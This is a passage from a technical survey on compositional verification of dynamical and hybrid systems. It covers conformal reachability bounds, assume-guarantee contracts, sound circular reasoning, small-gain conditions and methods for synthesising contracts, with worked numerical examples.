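Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, give a statistical guarantee that does not require a list of possible terms. They sample trajectories from a simulator and train small neural networks, each predicting the state at a particular time directly from the starting state. A verification tool computes the reachable sets of these networks. Hashemi and colleagues then enlarge the sets to allow for prediction errors, using conformal inference.

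Conformal inference needs a set of runs that were not used in training. Each run's score is its largest scaled prediction error at any time. The method sorts the scores of all L runs from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (L + 1)q, rounded up, where q is the desired probability. A new run from the same distribution has a score of at most this value with probability at least q. For 20,000 runs and a probability of 99.99%, this value is the second-largest score.

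The "PCA" in the name stands for principal component analysis, which finds dominant directions in the same way as proper orthogonal decomposition. The method applies PCA to the prediction errors rather than the state, so it does not reduce the number of state variables. It centers and rotates the box of allowed errors to match their typical pattern, so the box can be smaller.

Hashemi and colleagues computed sets with a 99.99% guarantee for a simulated quadcopter with 12 variables, and sets with a 95% guarantee for a powertrain with 27 variables and three modes over 4,000 time steps. The networks predict each state directly, so the method does not need to compute where a set meets a guard.

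The guarantee can also hold when the simulator differs from the real system, if the user knows a limit τ on how much the probability of any event concerning the scores can differ between the two. The method then picks a score high enough for a probability of about q + τ. For the powertrain, the noise in the real system had a 20% larger covariance, and the paper states without derivation that τ = 4% is sufficient, so the method used a target of about 99% to guarantee 95%. Since q + τ has to stay below 100%, a guarantee of 99.99% requires τ to be less than 0.01 percentage points.

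A bound for every trajectory covers the worst allowed starting state and input. A 99.99% guarantee allows one run in 10,000, on average, to leave the computed set. If a group of starting states makes up less than 0.01% of the distribution, every run from that group could leave the set without violating the guarantee. If the real system starts from those states more often than the simulated one did, for example because a new controller steers it there, the 99.99% figure no longer applies unless τ covers the change.

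## Assume-guarantee rules and when circular assumptions are sound

Assume-guarantee reasoning leaves the model at full size and splits the proof instead. This is straightforward if dependencies between components run in only one direction. If two components rely on each other, the argument can become circular and is then valid only under extra conditions.

Computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning for programs that run in parallel. In the early 1980s, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy gave rules for processes that exchange messages, and Cliff Jones gave similar rules for programs that share variables. Amir Pnueli then brought the idea into temporal logic, a language for stating properties with words such as "always" and "eventually".

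### The basic rule

The usual notation is a triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is a component, A is an assumption about its environment and P is a property. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) says that the triple holds if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Writing "true" in place of A means that M needs no assumption.

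The simplest rule for two components has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

The conclusion is ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩, where ∥ means that the components run together. The rule is valid because the combined system contains M₂ and therefore satisfies A by the second premise. Since it satisfies A and also contains M₁, it satisfies P by the first premise.

Suppose a boiler keeps its water between 50 and 60 degrees whatever happens elsewhere, and a room stays between 18 and 22 degrees as long as its radiator receives water in that range. By the rule, the room stays between 18 and 22 degrees when the boiler supplies the radiator. The proof for the room uses the water temperature range in place of the boiler's full model, which may have many state variables and several modes.

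The rule is also complete, meaning that if the combined system satisfies P, some assumption makes both premises true. One can always use M₂ itself as A, but this saves no work. A useful assumption is much simpler than M₂ but still strong enough to prove P. Finding one by hand is hard, but a program can learn one if the components have finitely many states.

If the second premise fails, the system may still be safe, because the assumption may have been stronger than necessary. But the weakest assumption holds in exactly those environments where M₁ satisfies P, so if M₂ violates it, the combined system violates P.

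### Contracts

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) develops an algebra for pairs of assumptions and guarantees. It is intended for industries such as car and aircraft manufacturing, where one company assembles subsystems from many suppliers.

In this algebra, a run is a complete record of how all the variables change over time. A component M, an assumption A and a guarantee G are all sets of runs. The component satisfies the contract (A, G) if

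M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every run of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. If ¬A stands for all runs outside A, the condition is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A. Replacing G by G ∪ ¬A therefore does not change which components satisfy the contract. This step is called saturation, and the formulas below apply to saturated contracts.

A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much:

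A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

For example, a contract that guarantees a room temperature between 19 and 21 degrees for any outdoor temperature from −20 to 40 refines one that guarantees 18 to 22 degrees for outdoor temperatures from −10 to 35. Any component that satisfies the first contract also satisfies the second.

The composition of two contracts describes the combined system. Its guarantee and assumption are

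G = G₁ ∩ G₂,

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The second formula gives the weakest assumption that, together with both guarantees, implies both original assumptions. If the first contract assumes y ≤ 1 and guarantees x ≤ 1, and the second guarantees y ≤ 1 with no assumption, then the composed assumption contains every run, because the second contract guarantees what the first assumes.

If M₁ and M₂ satisfy their saturated contracts, then M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂. The combined system's runs, M₁ ∩ M₂, therefore lie inside G₁ ∩ G₂, so the combined system satisfies the composed contract. The designer separately checks that the composed contract refines the contract for the whole system.

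Contracts let an engineer replace one component without verifying the others again. If a supplier delivers a new version of M₁ with a contract that refines the old one, the new version also satisfies the old contract. The proof for M₂ did not involve M₁ itself, and the check that the composed contract is strong enough involved only contracts, so both remain valid.

A component can also have several contracts. Benveniste and colleagues give an example with a control unit and a monitoring unit, either of which may fail. One contract assumes that the control unit works and guarantees that the output is correct. Another assumes that the monitoring unit works and guarantees that the system never produces a particular dangerous output. Combining contracts for the same component means taking the intersection of their guarantees, as before, but the union of their assumptions. The combined contract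 therefore assumes only that at least one unit works.

### Circular assumptions

Suppose the first component guarantees x ≤ 1 if y ≤ 1, and the second guarantees y ≤ 1 if x ≤ 1. These contracts do not ensure that both values are at most 1. If the first component sets x equal to y and the second sets y equal to x, both without delay, then x = y = 5 is possible. Both contracts still hold in that case because their assumptions are false.

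The contract algebra treats this case correctly. Composing the two saturated contracts gives the guarantee that x and y are either both at most 1 or both above 1, and the assumption that they are not both above 1. The fallacy is to drop this assumption without proving it.

Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, show that in a network where each component has its own goal, the contracts alone prove that every component reaches its goal, with no assumption remaining, if and only if two conditions hold. First, each component's goal must imply what its neighbors assume about it. Second, there must be no cycle in the graph that has an arrow from one component to another whenever the first could behave in a way that violates the second's assumption about it.

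An engineer can break a cycle by merging its components, which gives a larger verification problem. The engineer can also weaken an assumption until the neighboring component cannot violate it. For instance, a tank's proof might allow for any position of the inlet valve. The proof then no longer depends on the valve's guarantee, but the tank's own guarantee is harder to prove.

Cycles can also be sound if the contracts account for the order of events. A plain "if the assumption always holds, the guarantee always holds" ignores that order, so it allows a component to violate its guarantee first, provided its environment violates the assumption later, as Abadi and Lamport explain in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). No real component could rely on that later violation. In the earlier *Composing Specifications*, they had excluded such behavior with a special operator, an approach they later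 considered a mistake. *Conjoining Specifications* instead requires the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption.

In discrete time, this makes the circular argument valid. Suppose

xₖ₊₁ = yₖ,  yₖ₊₁ = xₖ,

and both values start at 1 or below. Each guarantee at step k + 1 depends only on the other component's behavior up to step k. If both values are at most 1 up to step k, both are therefore at most 1 at step k + 1, and by induction they never exceed 1. One delay in the loop is enough. If xₖ₊₁ = yₖ but yₖ = xₖ, the bound passes from x₀ to y₀, then to x₁, y₁ and so on. The components that copy each other instantly do not meet the new condition, because x exceeds 1 at the same step as y and not one step later.

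In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, Namjoshi and Trefler found that several sound circular rules are incomplete, so some true properties of a combined system cannot be proved with these rules. The paper also gives a circular rule that is both sound and complete.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to finding inductive invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves. Dardik and Kang find one for each component under its contract, and together these conditions form an inductive invariant of the whole system. With some manual help, they used the method on an industrial database protocol that existing automatic tools could not handle.

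However, the extra step can be hard to provide. Kanno and colleagues report that methods for building controllers with this property exist for some classes of temporal-logic specifications, but they know of no general method.

### Why continuous time needs more

In continuous time there is no next step. Consider

x' = √|y|,  y' = √|x|,

with both variables starting at zero. As long as y is zero, x does not change, so x is zero too. The same holds with the roles exchanged. But x = y = t²/4 is also a solution, because its rate of change is t/2, which is the square root of t²/4.

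Both guarantees hold at time zero and fail at every later time. Yet neither component has broken its contract, because whenever x is above zero, y has already been above zero, and vice versa. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) uses a version of this example with one component whose output is its own input.

They distinguish two ways of satisfying a contract:

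- **Weak satisfaction:** whenever the inputs meet the assumption up to time t, the state and output meet the guarantee up to time t.
- **Strong satisfaction:** in addition, the output starts within the guarantee and continues to meet it until t + δ, for some δ > 0.

The value of δ may depend on the trajectory and on t. In the square-root example, y could start rising immediately after t, and x would rise with it, so no δ works and satisfaction is only weak.

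If the connections between components form no loops, weak satisfaction is enough, provided each component's guarantee implies what its neighbors assume. With loops, Saoud and colleagues require at least one component in every loop to satisfy its contract strongly. The guarantees must also satisfy a closure condition: if an output meets its guarantee at every time before t, it also meets it at t. (Assumptions about inputs from outside the network must hold for every initial part of a run if they hold for the whole.)

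The proof considers the latest time T before which all guarantees hold. They also hold at T by the closure condition. The strongly satisfied contract extends one guarantee to T + δ, and the weakly satisfied contracts then extend the others to T + δ, one after another around the loop. All guarantees therefore hold beyond T, which contradicts the choice of T.

Without closure, the extensions could keep getting shorter, lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and never get past time 1. For example, suppose a component copies its input to its output, starts at zero and has the contract that the output stays strictly between −1 and 1 if the input does. For continuous signals, satisfaction is strong, because a value strictly inside the range needs some time to leave it. But if the output is fed back as the input, any continuous signal that starts at zero is a solution, including x = t, which reaches 1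 at time 1. If the range includes its endpoints, the closure condition holds but satisfaction is no longer strong, because an input at exactly 1 may exceed 1 immediately afterwards.

### Making the loop sound

Adding a delay can ensure strong satisfaction. If x responds to the value that y had 0.1 time units earlier, and y was zero before the start, x stays at zero for 0.1 time units after y becomes nonzero, which rules out the solution t²/4. Sampling also works, because a component that reads its input only at certain instants cannot react to a change before the next sampling instant.

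Another way is to leave room between guarantees and assumptions. Take

x' = √y − x,  y' = √x − y,

again starting from zero. If y stays between 0 and 4, its square root is at most 2, so x stays between 0 and 2. The same holds with x and y exchanged. Because x changes continuously, it takes some time to rise from 2 to 2.1. The first component therefore strongly satisfies a contract with the slightly weaker guarantee that x stays below or at 2.1, and this still implies the second component's assumption that x is at most 4.

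The circular argument is now valid, and both variables stay between 0 and 2. The equations still have more than one solution, including x = y = (1 − e^(−t/2))², which rises from zero towards 1, but every solution stays within that range. The same kind of argument yields a version of the small-gain theorem. The argument does not work when a contract requires both variables to be exactly zero, because such a contract allows no deviation from zero.

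Circular assumptions are sound for many physical systems without a delay or extra room. Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough, even with loops, if each contract restricts variables to fixed ranges and the rates of change and outputs have finite Lipschitz constants. The assumed input ranges must also be bounded and include their endpoints.

A component weakly satisfies such a contract exactly when there is a closed set K of states that it cannot leave while its inputs stay in their assumed range. At every point on the boundary of K, the velocity must point inward or along the boundary for every allowed input. If two connected components have sets K₁ and K₂, and each component's guarantee implies the other's assumption, the velocity of the combined system also satisfies this condition for every pair of states from K₁ and K₂. The Lipschitz condition then ensures that no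 trajectory leaves K₁ × K₂.

This resolves the problem of two rooms that share a wall. Let their temperatures follow

x' = 0.1(y − x),  y' = 0.1(x − y),

and let both start between 18 and 22 degrees. When x is 22 and y is at most 22, x cannot rise. When x is 18 and y is at least 18, it cannot fall. The same is true of y, so both rooms stay in range, and they cannot leave it at the same moment. In the square-root example, the velocity at (0, 0) is zero and passes the boundary test, but the square root is infinitely steep at zero. It has no Lipschitz constant there, and trajectories can escape.

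### Systems that flow and jump

*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) extends weak and strong satisfaction to hybrid systems. Resets, or jumps, take no time, and several can occur at the same instant, so the paper labels each point in a trajectory with the elapsed time t and the number of jumps j so far. When components jump at different times, the combined system needs a shared count. If one component jumps once at time 1 and twice at time 1.5, and another jumps once at time 0.5, the shared count reaches four.

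Strong satisfaction now has two cases. If the system is changing continuously when the assumption last holds, the output must meet the guarantee for some further time δ. If the system jumps at that moment, the output must meet the guarantee after the jump. The second case is the same as the extra step in discrete time, and it allows a reset to use the other component's value from before the jump. If x instead took y's new value while y took x's new value, there would again be an instantaneous loop.

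Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that strong satisfaction is sufficient for a system whose output feeds back into its own input, if the guarantee is a closed set inside the assumption. Weak satisfaction is enough when one system feeds another without a loop.

A margin between guarantee and assumption also works, but it must now be larger than the largest possible jump. The paper's example is a system with input w that follows x' = √w − x while x is below 0.9 and jumps to 0.1w when x is 0.9 or more. The contract assumes that w is between 0 and a² and guarantees that x is between 0 and a. The paper requires a ≥ 11, but the system then doesn't satisfy the contract even weakly. For a = 11, the input may be 121, and a jump then takes x to 12.1, above the guaranteed maximum of 11.

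The method does work for a = 5. The input is then at most 25, so x is at most 2.5 after a jump. If x starts at 0.1, as in the paper, no jump changes it by more than 2.5. Weakening the guarantee from 5 to 8 leaves enough room for any jump, and 8 is still well below the assumed limit of 25.

The result for fixed ranges and finite Lipschitz constants also carries over. Continuous motion must pass the boundary test, and every reset must take states in K to states in K for all allowed inputs. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud leave tools for checking these conditions to future work, so an engineer still needs another method to find K or verify each component's contract.

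### Safety and liveness

The circular arguments so far concern safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a run violates a safety property, the violation already appears in some finite part of the run. A proof can therefore move forward in time and show that no component fails first and that the components cannot all fail at once.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can violate it. Suppose each of two robots has a contract to move eventually if the other eventually moves. Both contracts hold if neither robot ever moves, so the contracts do not prove that either robot will move. Requiring each guarantee to hold longer than its assumption does not help, because neither robot has violated its guarantee at any finite time.

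A deadline removes this difficulty in principle. "The robot moves within ten steps" is a safety property, since a robot that has not moved after ten steps has failed. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) handles goals with a fixed time limit. Its contracts limit how strongly the neighbors can disturb a component at each step, so one component's progress does not depend on assuming that another will eventually progress.

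When there is no deadline, a common approach is to assume only safety properties and allow liveness properties in the guarantees. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) gives a proof rule that covers both kinds of property.

*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to a two-layer controller. A planner measures the system at regular intervals and sends a target value, called a reference, to a faster controller, which steers the system towards it in continuous time. The goal is for the system to stay in a safe set at all times and eventually remain close to a chosen state.

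The lower layer alone keeps the system safe, by slowing or stopping changes to the reference whenever following them could take the system out of the safe set. This works for any command from the planner, so the safety proof assumes nothing about the planner and is not circular. If the planner finds no feasible plan, it repeats its last reference, and the system stays safe but may stop making progress.

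Progress requires both layers. The planner limits how much the reference changes from one interval to the next, and the lower layer guarantees that the tracked variables are close to the reference by the end of each interval, which requires the interval to be at least as long as the lower layer takes to settle. The planner assumes that its prediction of the next measurement is wrong by at most a fixed amount, and the tracking guarantee has to ensure this.

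The circular dependence is spread over time, because the reference for one interval depends only on the measurement at its start, and the tracking error during that interval affects only later plans. Takayama and colleagues can therefore use induction over the intervals. The planner's stability then brings the measurements to within a distance of the goal that depends on the prediction error. They demonstrated the method in simulations of an energy store, in which a supercapacitor absorbs fast disturbances and a battery slowly approaches its target charge.

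Their liveness proof has a gap. Their definition requires the system to stay close to the goal at all times after some point, but the proof bounds the distance only when the planner takes a measurement. Closing the gap requires a limit on how far the system can move away between measurements.

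## Finding workable contracts for coupled continuous dynamics

Assume-guarantee rules help only if the components' contracts are compatible, and finding such contracts is harder than checking them. Allowing a component a wider range makes its own guarantee easier to keep, but its neighbors then have to tolerate larger disturbances. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) noted that there was important work on using contracts but little on finding them.

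### The small-gain condition

Take two components with one variable each:

x₁' = −x₁ + a x₂ + w₁,

x₂' = −x₂ + a x₁ + w₂.

Both variables start at zero, the disturbances w₁ and w₂ stay between −1 and 1, and a ≥ 0 is the coupling strength. The simplest contract requires each variable to stay within r of zero as long as the other does.

To check it for the first component, suppose x₁ has reached r. Its rate of change is then at most −r + ar + 1, and the contract holds if this is never positive, which requires

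r ≥ 1/(1 − a).

The smallest workable r is therefore 2 for a = 0.5 and 10 for a = 0.9, and no r works for a = 1. These limits are exact for this system. If both disturbances stay at 1, both variables approach 1/(1 − a) for the first two values of a and grow without limit for a = 1. The circular argument is sound because the contract uses fixed ranges and the equations have finite Lipschitz constants.

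The number a is the gain of each component, the factor by which a limit on its input carries over to its output. In general, suppose that the limits on two components satisfy

|x₁| ≤ γ₁ max|x₂| + β₁ and |x₂| ≤ γ₂ max|x₁| + β₂.

The small-gain condition is γ₁γ₂ < 1, so a disturbance shrinks when it travels once round the loop. It implies

|x₁| ≤ (β₁ + γ₁β₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

Saoud and colleagues derive the version for one component whose output is also its input. The limit is then β/(1 − γ), which is again 1/(1 − a) when γ = a and β = 1.

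Only the product of the gains matters, so a strong coupling in one direction is harmless if the coupling back is weak enough. If the first equation contains 2x₂ and the second 0.1x₁, no single r works for both variables, because r would have to be at least 2r + 1. The contracts work if the variables have separate ranges, with 3.75 for x₁ and 1.375 for x₂.

In a larger network, every eigenvalue of the matrix of gains must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. For example, if each of 100 components has a gain of 0.02 from each of the other 99, the gains into one component add up to 1.98 and no set of ranges works. Any two of these components alone would easily satisfy the condition.

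### When the sign of the coupling matters

Now change the sign of one coupling:

x₁' = −x₁ + a x₂ + w₁,

x₂' = −x₂ − a x₁ + w₂.

This system is stable for every a. When x₂ pushes x₁ up, x₁ pushes x₂ back down. But the contract with the range r still requires r ≥ 1/(1 − a) and fails at a = 1. The contract limits only the size of x₂, so the proof for the first component has to allow x₂ to stay at r while x₁ is also at r, even though the real second component could not do this.

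A better contract describes the exchange of energy. Take x₁² and x₂² as the energies of the two components. They change at the rates

(x₁²)' = −2x₁² + 2a x₁x₂ + 2x₁w₁,

(x₂²)' = −2x₂² − 2a x₁x₂ + 2x₂w₂.

The term 2a x₁x₂ is the energy that the first component gains from the second, and the same term appears in the second equation with a minus sign. When the equations are added, it cancels. The total energy E = x₁² + x₂² therefore satisfies

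E' ≤ −2E + 2√2 √E.

The right side is zero at E = 2 and negative above it, so a system that starts at zero stays within √2 of zero for every value of a.

The table compares these limits with the largest value that either variable can actually approach.

| a | Limit from the range contract | Largest value, equal signs | Energy limit, opposite signs | Largest value, opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
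| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 1 | none | unlimited | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 2 | none | unlimited | 1.41 | 1.27 |

The energy proof is still compositional. The first component's contract is that, for any x₂, the rate of change of x₁² is at most −2x₁² + 2|x₁| + 2a x₁x₂. An engineer can check this from the first equation alone, and the argument is not circular because the contract assumes no bound on x₂. Control theorists call such a contract a dissipation inequality. It suits physical connections that only pass energy between parts, such as a spring between two masses.

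The energies may need weights for the coupling terms to cancel. If the first equation contains 4x₂ and the second −x₁, the terms cancel in x₁² + 4x₂² but not in x₁² + x₂². If the coupling terms have the same sign, no positive weights make them cancel, and for a ≥ 1 no choice of energies could give a limit, because the variables can grow without bound.

### Starting from a guess and correcting it

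One way to find a contract is to start with ranges that may be too wide and improve them step by step. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Kim, Arcak and Seshia, 2017) gives each component a family of contracts. In the two-variable example, the family contains, for every r, the contract "if |x₂| never exceeds r, then |x₁| never exceeds ar + 1".

The user supplies this family and one starting bound known to be valid. If a = 0.5 and |x₂| is known never to exceed 100, the first contract bounds |x₁| by 51, the second then bounds |x₂| by 26.5, and the bounds continue through 14.25 and about 8.1 towards 2. When the small-gain condition holds, the sequence converges to the same limit from any starting bound. For systems with finite gains, the proof can therefore start from the finite, possibly unknown, size that the signals reach up to some time T and still obtain a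 bound that holds for all T.

The parameter can also appear in a temporal-logic formula. Kim and colleagues' example has two consecutive freeway segments, each with five road links, for ten variables in total. The upstream segment sends vehicles to the downstream segment, whose free space limits how many can enter. The property requires traffic to recover repeatedly, meaning that at each of the first four five-minute steps, a favorable condition must hold at that step or within the next two. If the downstream segment repeatedly has space for at least 10 − s vehicles, the upstream demand repeatedly falls to 0.9s + 4 or less. If the demand repeatedly falls to d or less, the space repeatedly reaches at least 10 − 0.2d.

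Since the upstream demand can never exceed 10, d = 10 is a valid starting value. The next values are 5.8 and 5.04, and the limit is 4.88. A solver proved each segment's contract by searching exhaustively for a violation and finding none. Al Khatib and Zamani use the same kind of contract to design a controller for each component separately, and then check a condition similar to the small-gain condition.

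Monir and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from the safety requirement. Their inputs are the equations of each component in discrete time, the couplings, and a requirement for each component over a fixed number of steps. For two components, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the largest disturbance that the first component can tolerate while meeting its requirement. They call this its resilience.
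2. Turn this tolerance into a limit on the second component's state, and add the limit to the second component's requirement.
3. Compute how much disturbance the second component can tolerate under its new requirement, and add the resulting limit to the first component's requirement.
4. Repeat until neither requirement changes.

The same idea applies to the two-variable example with a required range of ±5 for all time. For a = 0.5, the first component can tolerate a coupling term of up to 4, which allows |x₂| to reach 8. This is weaker than the existing requirement, so the search ends at once with r = 5. For a = 0.9, the allowed range shrinks to 4.4, 3.8, 3.1, 2.4, 1.5 and finally 0.6, which is too small even for a component's own disturbance. The search correctly fails, because no r below 10 works.

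For a = 0.5, Kim and colleagues' approach leads to the smallest workable range, 2, and Monir and colleagues' approach leads to the largest range the requirement allows, 5. The smaller range gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less freedom to replace a component later.

Monir and colleagues prove that the contracts are correct if the algorithm stops, but not that it always stops. With two components, the algorithm finds the largest assumptions that limit every part of the disturbance equally. With more than two, the user has to decide how to divide each component's tolerance among its neighbors, and a poor division can make the assumptions smaller than necessary.

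Their largest linear example has three components with two variables each. Their nonlinear example is a small power grid with five voltages, each of which must be within 45 volts of 450 volts at the fifteenth step. In another example, they estimate the tolerance from 13 samples with a stated confidence of 95%, so that result is statistical.

*Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016) presents a tool for nonlinear continuous systems that needs only the equations and the starting set, because it finds the assumptions while it computes the reachable set. Within a limited region of the state space, the tool computes the reachable set of each group of variables separately, treating the other groups' variables as unknown inputs that can take any value in that region. The results are valid as long as the state stays in the region. When the state is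 about to leave, the tool moves to another region, which becomes a new mode of a hybrid automaton.

In the two-variable example with a = 1, suppose the region is the box where both variables are between −0.5 and 0.5. While x₂ is in the box, x₁ is at most 1.5(1 − e^(−t)), which reaches 0.5 after about 0.41 time units. By symmetry, x₂ cannot leave earlier, so the box is a valid assumption for that long. The method can therefore give bounds for a finite time even when no contract holds forever.

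The benchmarks had 7 to 30 variables. The result is an over-approximation of the reachable set, and its tightness depends partly on what information the tool keeps when it changes regions. If the tool kept only a separate range for each variable, it would lose the relation between x₁ and x₂, and the ranges for the stable pair with opposite signs would grow without limit for a ≥ 1.

### Searching all contracts at once

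An iterative search for contracts can fail if it starts from a bad guess. Ghasemi and colleagues report this weakness in their earlier method, which handled more than 1,000 variables but could miss a solution if the first contracts were unsuitable. Their 2020 method avoids this problem for linear systems in discrete time by making the search convex. If two sets of contracts work, every set between them also works, so the search cannot get stuck.

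In the two-variable example with separate ranges r₁ and r₂, the contracts work if

r₁ ≥ a r₂ + 1 and r₂ ≥ a r₁ + 1.

Each inequality holds on one side of a straight line, so the workable pairs form a convex region. A search for a workable pair can start at r₁ = r₂ = 1 with a = 0.5. Each variable then needs a range of 1.5, so each range is 0.5 too small and the total shortfall is 1. Widening a range by a small amount h reduces its own shortfall by h and increases the neighbor's by only 0.5h, so the total falls until both ranges reach 2. For a = 1, the two effects cancel and the total never falls below 2.

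Ghasemi and colleagues find contracts using zonotopes. The user supplies the equations, the allowed states and control inputs, and the disturbances. The user also supplies a zonotope for each component, and the algorithm can stretch or shrink the zonotope's generators. For given contracts, the algorithm solves a linear program for each component to find a controller and a set of states in which the controller can keep the component. The program's result is how far these states and inputs extend beyond what the contract allows.

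Solving a linear program also gives the rate at which its result would change if any limit moved slightly. The algorithm sums these rates over all components to find how to adjust the contracts, then solves the programs again. If the total distance reaches zero, the controllers keep every component within its limits. The test for whether one zonotope contains another can miss a containment, so if the smallest total is above zero, the user can allow more complicated sets and try again.

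Ghasemi and colleagues tested the method on random networks of components with two variables each. They placed the components at random in a square and coupled those less than 10 units apart, with a strength proportional to a parameter λ. The table compares the compositional search with two methods that each solve one large program. The first finds a single controller that uses the whole state, and the second finds separate controllers.

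| Variables | λ | One controller | Separate controllers, one program | Compositional search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 1,047 s | 192 s | 0.64 s |
| 100 | 0.1 | timed out | 961 s | 3.6 s |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | timed out | timed out | 26.6 s |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | timed out | timed out | 217 s |

The times for the compositional search leave out the time to set up the programs. More importantly, the networks became easier to solve as they grew. More neighbors mean more total disturbance, so Ghasemi and colleagues lowered λ to ensure that a solution would always exist. The largest network packs 20 times as many components as the 1,000-variable network into the same square, so each component has about 20 times as many neighbors. But each coupling is 1,000 times weaker, so the total coupling into a component is about 50 times weaker. The result shows that the method can process 20,000 variables,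 but not that it can find contracts for a strongly coupled network of that size.

A smaller example has much stronger couplings, with coefficients of up to 0.8 from the third component into the first. The coefficients in the other direction are at most 0.02, so disturbances still shrink as they travel around the loop.

The method can also use contracts that change over time. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) likewise defines a contract with separate sets of disturbances, states and inputs for each time step. Such contracts can work over a finite period even when a fixed range does not. In the two-variable example with a = 1, each variable stays within t of zero at time t if the other does, so both stay within 5 for the first five time units.

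### Combining Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function proves that a system without input returns to an equilibrium, because the function is zero there, positive elsewhere, and decreases along trajectories. Capucci and Myers (2026) treat these functions as contracts in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. They aim to show input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the starting state dies away and the size of the inputs limits the remaining distance from the equilibrium.

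The user supplies a Lyapunov function for each component, a limit on how much inputs can increase that function, and a diagram of the connections. The method then adds the functions. Each connection reduces the natural decay by an amount called the slack, and the total slack must leave enough decay for the whole system to be stable.

For the two-variable example, x₁² satisfies

(x₁²)' ≤ −x₁² + (a x₂ + w₁)².

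Without disturbances, the last term is a²x₂². Adding the corresponding inequality for x₂² gives

(x₁² + x₂²)' ≤ −(1 − a²)(x₁² + x₂²).

Some decay remains only if a is less than 1, which is the small-gain condition again. Squaring the input removes its sign, so this version gives the same answer for both signs of the coupling. Capucci and Myers's general rule also lets an assumption depend on the component's own output, so it could in principle include the term 2a x₁x₂ and use the cancellation.

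The worked example connects two systems in series, x₁' = −x₁ + w and x₂' = −x₂ + 10x₁, and shows that the slack condition depends on how the functions are scaled. The condition fails for the functions x₁² and x₂² because the connection contributes up to 100x₁². Replacing x₂² with x₂²/1000 reduces this contribution to 0.1x₁², and the condition holds. The system is the same in both cases, so a failed check may only mean that the functions need rescaling.

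The framework provides proof rules but no search algorithm or computed benchmarks, and Capucci and Myers leave a practical implementation to future work. Proving safety would also require deriving numerical limits on the outputs from the stability result.

### Where to cut the system

The division into components can matter more than the search method. Consider two pairs of variables, with strong coupling inside each pair and weak coupling between them:

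x₁' = −x₁ + 5x₂ + 0.1x₃ + w₁,  x₂' = −x₂ − 5x₁ + w₂,

x₃' = −x₃ + 5x₄ + 0.1x₁ + w₃,  x₄' = −x₄ − 5x₃ + w₄.

If x₁ and x₃ are in different components, with x₂ grouped with x₁ and x₄ with x₃, the energy calculation works inside each component. A contract that keeps each pair within r of zero then needs only r ≥ √2 + 0.1r, so r = 1.58 is enough. Grouping x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ still gives each component two variables, but the gain in each direction rises to at least 5, so no contract that only limits sizes can work.

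A sensible first step is to draw a graph of the variables, with an arrow from one to another if the first appears in the equation for the second. Variables that influence one another form a group, and there are no loops between groups. A tool can therefore analyze the groups in order, passing each computed range to the next, without a small-gain condition. Chen, Mover and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Compositional Relational Abstraction for Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, use a dependency graph to split equations automatically. They describe how each smaller component's state can change over a time step, then combine these descriptions into a model that software verification tools can check.

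If one loop contains nearly all the variables, this step does not help, and the engineer has to cut some couplings. Kanno and colleagues treat the division into components as a design choice for networks with temporal-logic goals. Small components take less computation, but the engineer has to treat more of the neighbors' behavior as unknown disturbance, which makes the proof more conservative. In simulations of connected water tanks, the choice of components balances computation against conservatism.

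Merging components usually makes assumptions unnecessary, but it can also create a circular dependence. Suppose four tanks are connected in a ring. Tank 2 relies on an assumption that tank 1 could violate, tank 4 relies on one that tank 3 could violate, and there are no other assumptions of this kind. The dependence is not circular, but merging tanks 2 and 3 into one component and tanks 4 and 1 into another makes each component rely on the other. Kanno and colleagues prove that contracts which work for the individual tanks work for every grouping exactly when no grouping can create a pair of components that rely on each other in this way.

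Sometimes a change of variables removes the coupling altogether. In the original two-variable example, the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ satisfy

s' = −(1 − a)s + w₁ + w₂,  d' = −(1 + a)d + w₁ − w₂,

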